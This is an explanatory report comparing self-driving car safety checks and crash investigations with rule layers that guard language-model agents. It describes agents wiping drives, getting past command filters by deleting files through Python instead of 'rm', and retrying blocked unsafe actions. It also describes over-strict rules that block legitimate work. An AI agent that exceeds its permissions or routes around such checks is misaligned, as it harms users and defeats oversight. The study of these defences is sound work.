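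Measuring how well a check prevents serious crashes also takes many miles. Suppose a planner would have one serious crash every 10 million miles without a check, and the check prevents half of them. A company could expect about 20 crashes in 200 million miles without the check and about 10 in another 200 million with it. The standard deviation of the difference is √(20 + 10), or about 5.5, so a real halving would often be hard to distinguish from chance. No responsible company would drive 200 million miles without a check it believed worked.

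A company could instead record every path that the check blocks and simulate what would have happened if the car had followed it. If 50 of 1,000 blocked paths led to simulated collisions, the check would have prevented up to 50 collisions, and the other 950 interventions may have been unnecessary. Other road users in the simulation would have to react to the car, as they do in Waymo's. The company would learn little this way about dangerous paths that the check allowed, so it would also have to search its logs for near misses.

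The public data are a poor basis for comparing Tesla's software before and after the change of planner, even though the cars stayed the same. Fortune cites a tracking website on which the distance between critical interventions in city driving rose from 21 to 40 miles. Tesla had already moved city driving to the end-to-end network, so this seems to compare two learned versions. The highway figures for version 12.5 combine software from before and after the change. Drivers also differ in when they intervene, and those who contribute data may not be typical.

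The most severe crashes can be missing from a company's own data. A 2026 letter published by Senator Markey's office warns that Tesla receives nothing automatically if a crash destroys the car's communication system. Tesla's safety report acknowledges that damage and poor mobile coverage can affect the data Tesla captures. If, for example, 1 per cent of minor crashes but 20 per cent of fatal ones go unrecorded, the data will make the fleet look safer than it is, especially for fatal crashes.

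### What the federal investigations show

NHTSA's investigation of traffic violations covers about 2.9 million Teslas and began with 58 reported incidents, 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a car using FSD entered a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles. At least some of the cars in the red-light incidents seem to have stopped completely first. Other drivers reported that FSD moved into oncoming lanes or went straight from a turning lane.

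A written limit should prevent these kinds of behaviour, but whether it would have done so depends on what the software perceived. A rule against entering on red could have held the car back only if the software had not mistaken the light for green. Some drivers complained that the display showed the wrong signal, which suggests that perception failed in at least some cases.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its investigation of FSD in glare, fog and dust to an engineering analysis on the basis of nine crashes, one of them fatal (NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026)). The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either did not detect that its cameras were impaired or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's responses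 revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

In June 2024, Tesla began developing an update to how its cars detect poor visibility. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. A better failsafe of this design would probably not have helped in the other six. NHTSA has also asked what Tesla did to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused more real hazards to go undetected.

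Not all nine crashes can be attributed to end-to-end driving. The fatal one happened on 28 November 2023, two months before version 12 reached ordinary customers, so the car was almost certainly still using hand-written planning. Others may also predate that release. Missing a vehicle in glare is primarily a perception failure, and it would make a hand-written planner fail as easily as a learned one.

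Later fatal crashes are even harder to interpret. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported on a Tesla that crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed a man. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three others. Parts of the public filings are redacted. Knowing that a driver assistance system was on does not establish that it caused the crash, and "Autopilot or FSD" does not identify which system was driving.

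Even complete files can be hard to search. In January 2026, Tesla asked NHTSA for more time to answer its questions about traffic violations (NHTSA, 2026). A search for words that might describe a violation had returned many unrelated records, and 8,313 still needed manual review. NHTSA separately found that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling could have led the company to report too few poor-visibility crashes.

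None of this evidence isolates the effect of written rules. Waymo's cars have lidar, a check and no driver, while Teslas running FSD rely on cameras and a human supervisor. A difference in their crash records could come from any of these features or from the roads they use.

### Reconstructing a crash without labels or rules

NTSB investigators could explain much of the Tempe crash because Uber's software had recorded a label and a predicted path at each step, and Uber could state the rules that connected them. If a car in a similar crash used an end-to-end network that kept no such outputs, investigators could still establish how the car moved, when it began to brake, what its cameras recorded and what the driver did. They could not directly determine why it had not braked sooner.

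Investigators could look for the cause of a failure by replaying the recorded data through the same network and editing the scene, for example by removing the bicycle, adding street lighting or starting the pedestrian a metre farther along. If the network braked in time without the bicycle, they would have good evidence that the bicycle contributed to the failure. But once the simulated car brakes, the original recording no longer matches what its cameras would see, so a simulator has to generate the later images.

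Kendall reasonably considers it naive to expect that an outcome in a complex intelligent machine can be traced to one line of code. The Tempe crash could not quite be traced to one line either, because several rules and limits combined. But Uber could remove the one-second hold and know that it was gone, whereas a developer who retrains a network can only test whether the failure returns. If the new version passes 300 independent variations of the crash, its true failure rate is probably below 1 per cent, because a system that failed 1 per cent of the time would pass all 300 only about 5 per cent of the time. This result applies only to the kinds of variation the developer tried.

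Developers can also have the network produce outputs that people can interpret. Tesla's network can produce a 3D reconstruction of the scene in about 220 milliseconds. A small version of a Tesla model that reasons in words already runs in FSD version 14. Nvidia's Alpamayo 2 Super writes out its reasoning with each planned path, which the company says makes it easier to tell whether perception, reasoning or the choice of action failed.

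Investigators should treat a learned driving system's displays and written explanations as evidence to test. A network could display a red light correctly while its path planner relies on something else, and a written explanation can be plausible without describing what produced the action. If the explanation is that the car slowed for a cyclist, investigators can remove the cyclist from the scene and replay it. If the car still slows, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

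In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asks Tesla for a timeline of each crash that starts 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline should include how the software classified signals and lane markings, whether those classifications conflicted with the map, the car's planned actions, and what the driver saw and did. In its 2026 letter, the agency also requests video and drawings of the planned path with the relevant road users. The table shows what an end-to-end system's recorder would need to keep to meet such requests.

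| Record | What investigators could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Sensor data, including the history the network was using | Whether the hazard was visible, and how the network responds in a replay |
| Exact software version, settings and map | Whether the replay uses the same system as the car |
| Planned path at each update | When the system first responded to the hazard |
| Detected objects, signal states and reasoning traces, if any | What the system appears to have recognised |
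| Inputs, threshold and decision of each safety check | Whether a written rule blocked, delayed or allowed the action |
| Alerts, driver attention and use of the controls | Whether the driver had time to intervene |

The sensor data take up by far the most space. By Elluswamy's figures, 30 seconds of video contain about 38 billion pixels, or 38 gigabytes at one byte per pixel. Compression would reduce that greatly, but the replayed images would then differ slightly from those the network received, which could matter if the network had nearly made a different decision. A car could keep only the last 30 seconds of uncompressed data, overwriting them continuously unless it crashed or braked hard.

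The recorder also has to keep working if the crash cuts its power, as may have happened in San Antonio. A backup power supply and protected memory in the car would preserve the data even if the crash destroyed the connection to the manufacturer.

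## Rule layers around other learned systems

Engineers also write rules to constrain learned systems that do not drive. A close parallel is the language-model agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions such as running a command, editing a file or making a payment. A rule layer between the model and its tools can block an action before it takes effect, much as Waymo's onboard check can block a planned path.

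### Comparing cars with other AI

Missy Cummings, an automation researcher and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, argued in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that driving software and language models both make statistical guesses, and that neither copes well with missing information. In one of her examples, a Cruise car hit an articulated bus in March 2023. The car's model had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected lidar data that showed the bus correctly.

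In the slides *Deploying AI*, Cummings offers five lessons for "any kind of algorithmic decision maker". The first is that coding errors replace human errors in operation. This fits Uber's one-second hold and Ford's speed threshold, which engineers had chosen long before the crashes.

Cummings also pointed out that a self-driving car can kill, whereas a language model may produce nonsense. That difference has narrowed now that language models act through tools. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including cases where an agent wiped an entire drive. In 40 per cent of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover from the harm, the user could recover only partly or not at all.

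Philip Koopman told the Center for Auto Safety, in *Artificial Intelligence and Auto Safety with Phil Koopman*, that the lessons of robotaxis "apply way past Robotaxis". He mainly means physical machines, such as humanoid robots, but he told Autonomous Vehicle International that his message concerns any computer with AI that can affect the outside world. An agent that makes payments arguably fits that description.

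Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* argues that cars are a poor model for regulating robots because cars drive on mapped roads under fixed traffic laws. This objection is strong for an agent that can run any command on a computer, but weaker for one that can only use a dozen airline booking functions under a written policy, because that environment is simpler than a street.

### How a rule stops an agent

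*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such rules. Each rule consists of a trigger, the conditions to check and a response. In one example, a bank transfer triggers the rule, which asks the user for approval if the recipient is not a family member.

A planned action, a change in the environment or the end of the task can trigger an AgentSpec rule. If the rule's conditions hold, AgentSpec can stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a predefined action or have the language model reconsider its plan.

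Suppose a household robot is told to pour water over a laptop. AgentSpec lets it find a mug, fill it and pick it up. Before the robot pours, a rule checks whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. A laptop is not on the list, so the rule stops the robot. The model does not have to recognise the danger, but whoever wrote the rule must have thought of pouring. This is the doer/checker pattern, usually with doing nothing as the fallback.

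### Unsafe actions stopped and harmless ones blocked

Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions. By their count, the agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts. In another 58, the agent's code did not contain the flaw in question. Excluding those, the rules caught 91 per cent. The researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm. They had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the rules would probably perform worse on unfamiliar ones.

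Later studies tried other ways of writing rules. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to turn a written policy into rules, then uses ordinary code to check that the rules could work. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) replays recorded agent sessions to check them against five general rules, such as requiring approval before a payment. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that an agent will stay safe and intervenes when that probability falls too low.

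| Test | Unsafe behaviour | Harmless work | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household tasks | Hazardous tasks carried out fell from as much as 79% to 0% | Safe tasks completed fell from 59% to 54% | About 1 ms per check |
| ProbGuard, household tasks, strictest setting | Unsafe outcomes fell from 41% to 3% | Tasks completed fell from 59% to 10% | Under 50 ms |
| NOMOS, airline service | Changes that broke the policy fell from 66% to 3% | Tasks completed rose from 39% to 48% | About 3 µs per check |
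| NOMOS, banking | Successful attacks fell from 47% to 0% | Tasks completed without an attack fell from 79% to 71% | Not measured separately |
| Kekatos and colleagues, recorded sessions | Rules flagged 70% of successful attacks | Rules flagged 29% of harmless sessions | Not measured |

In the airline test, the rules seem to have helped the agent finish its work. A forbidden change leaves the booking database in the wrong state, so the task fails, but if the rules block the change, the agent can try something else. The gain on single attempts could have been due to chance, but it was clearer when the agent had to succeed on every one of two, three or four attempts. In another group of tasks, the NOMOS rules reduced completion by up to 76 percentage points. Those tasks often required the agent to act on names or accounts it had found by reading, which the rules treated as a sign of attack.

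Individual rules also vary greatly in accuracy. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four rules by hand for an airline agent and raised its success rate from 30 to 42 per cent. The cancellation rule was right all 161 times it blocked an action, but the baggage rule was wrong 40 times out of 42. An average over the four rules would have hidden the baggage rule's high error rate.

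A rule can prevent itself from working. In NOMOS, one policy was to authenticate customers before doing anything else. The language model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two needed for authentication. Without the automatic checks, 8 of 14 airline rules in one test could not have worked. Uber's one-second hold similarly undermined the emergency braking that was meant to follow it.

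Rules add little time compared with a second language model that judges each action. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), rule checks took less than 10 milliseconds per session, while the judge took 1.2 seconds per action. The main drawback of written rules is therefore that they block some legitimate work. Most of these tests used small or older models, which probably break policies more often than current ones, so the benefits of adding rules may now be smaller.

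### Judging an action by its label

In Tempe, Uber's software predicted different movements for the same person depending on how it labeled her. Filters on agents' commands have a related weakness. They may block `rm`, the usual command for deleting a file, but allow a line of Python that deletes the same file. Zhong and colleagues found that filters that judged a command's text instead of its effect contributed to the problems in 52 of the 290 reports.

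Kekatos and colleagues found such errors in their own software, which recognised approvals by looking for certain words in tool names. The fragment "ack" also matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. Correcting this and a similar mistake raised the share of attacks detected from 62 to 70 per cent.

The comparison with Tempe is only partial. A text filter always gives the same command the same label, whereas Herzberg's label changed while she kept walking in the same direction. Software can also often check the effect of an action directly. The airline rules read the actual booking from the database. A car cannot undo a swerve, but YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, records what each command changes and holds the changes back until the user accepts them. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agent noticed the damage and undid it.

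Rules also need facts that do not come from the model they check. NOMOS accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent cannot satisfy a rule just by saying that the user has agreed.

### Discarding warnings and discarding permission

When Uber's software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, which showed her walking towards the car's lane. Many rule layers that check an AI agent's actions keep no comparable history. They examine the next action and perhaps one earlier fact, but a payment may be dangerous only because of where the agent found the account number.

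Agents can also lose instructions when the software condenses earlier text to keep a long session going. A user's warning may disappear this way, and such losses contributed to 28 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. Condensing the conversation would not remove a rule stored outside it.

The closest match to Uber's reset is a guard that cancels an action whenever the underlying record has changed. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested such a guard on a database. Suppose an agent plans to release a data snapshot that has passed validation. A new audit note and a failed validation would both change the record's version number, but only the failed validation would make the release unsafe. The guard that checked version numbers blocked 80 per cent of actions after harmless changes, while one that rechecked only the facts relevant to each action blocked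 none of them.

Both guards prevented every unsafe action that the researchers had planned for. In five other situations that the written conditions did not cover, the more selective guard let every unsafe action through, while the blunter version guard stopped three. The version guard was wasteful, but it gave some protection against hazards that the researchers had not listed.

Uber's reset and the version guard both discard an earlier conclusion after any change. Uber's software lost evidence of danger this way and drove on, whereas the version guard withdraws permission and stops the action. NOMOS withdraws permission by design, since a user's confirmation covers only one change and the agent must ask again before the next. Withdrawing permission too often leads to extra questions or unfinished work, which is usually a smaller risk than losing a warning.

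### When an agent can wait

Uber's hold used up the distance in which the car could have braked. An agent's action has usually not begun when a rule checks it, so a pause often only delays it. The rules of Kekatos and colleagues gave a warning before the final harmful action in 52 per cent of recorded successful attacks, and only at that action in another 18 per cent. A rule layer could still refuse the final action in both groups, although earlier steps might already have done some harm. In Tempe, a warning one update before the impact would have left only a tenth of a second to brake.

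Waiting is risky if the facts can change in the meantime. If a relevant fact changes at random, once an hour on average, the chance of a change during a 3-millisecond check is less than one in a million, but during a ten-minute wait for approval it is about 15 per cent. The software should therefore check again at the moment it acts. When Zheng and colleagues deliberately changed records between the check and the action, checking first was no safer than not checking. When the changes came at random times, at most 0.2 per cent of attempts were unsafe, because the gap between the check and the action was so short.

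Pausing also does not help if the danger continues without the agent, as when a household robot has left a stove on. ProbGuard is meant to warn earlier in such cases, but earlier warnings involve the same trade-off as emergency braking. In simulated driving, the setting with no false alarms warned of one collision only 0.34 seconds ahead. The strictest setting tested gave almost 24 seconds' warning but raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

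### What the person approving can see

Uber's operator got no alert when the hold began. AgentSpec handles this much better, because it shows the user the planned action and waits for an answer. But the request may not show the action's risks. Zhong and colleagues describe a user who approves `cargo build`, an ordinary command for compiling a program, which a malicious component could use to read the user's login key.

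People may also check less carefully as requests become routine. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined 11,429 reviews of agent-written code by 400 people. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 per cent fewer comments on specific lines. Better code could explain part of the change, but approval rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with calendar time. In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell.

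Fewer approvals do not always mean less supervision. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data showing that experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, more often turned on automatic approval but also more often interrupted the agent. They may be watching the work as a whole instead of checking each step. If so, they have to notice problems without being prompted, as Uber's operator had to.

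The hand-written airline rules more closely resemble the one-second delay in which Uber's system gave its operator no warning. If a rule fails with an error, the software logs the error and lets the agent's action go ahead. Reddy and colleagues chose this to avoid needless blocks, but a log entry does not alert a user who could have stopped the action. Pausing to ask the user would usually be safer for a cancellation or a payment.

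The agent also needs to be told why its action was blocked. Zheng and colleagues found that the model retried a blocked unsafe action 48 per cent of the time when told only that the record had changed, but less than 2 per cent of the time when also given the current facts and the condition that had failed.
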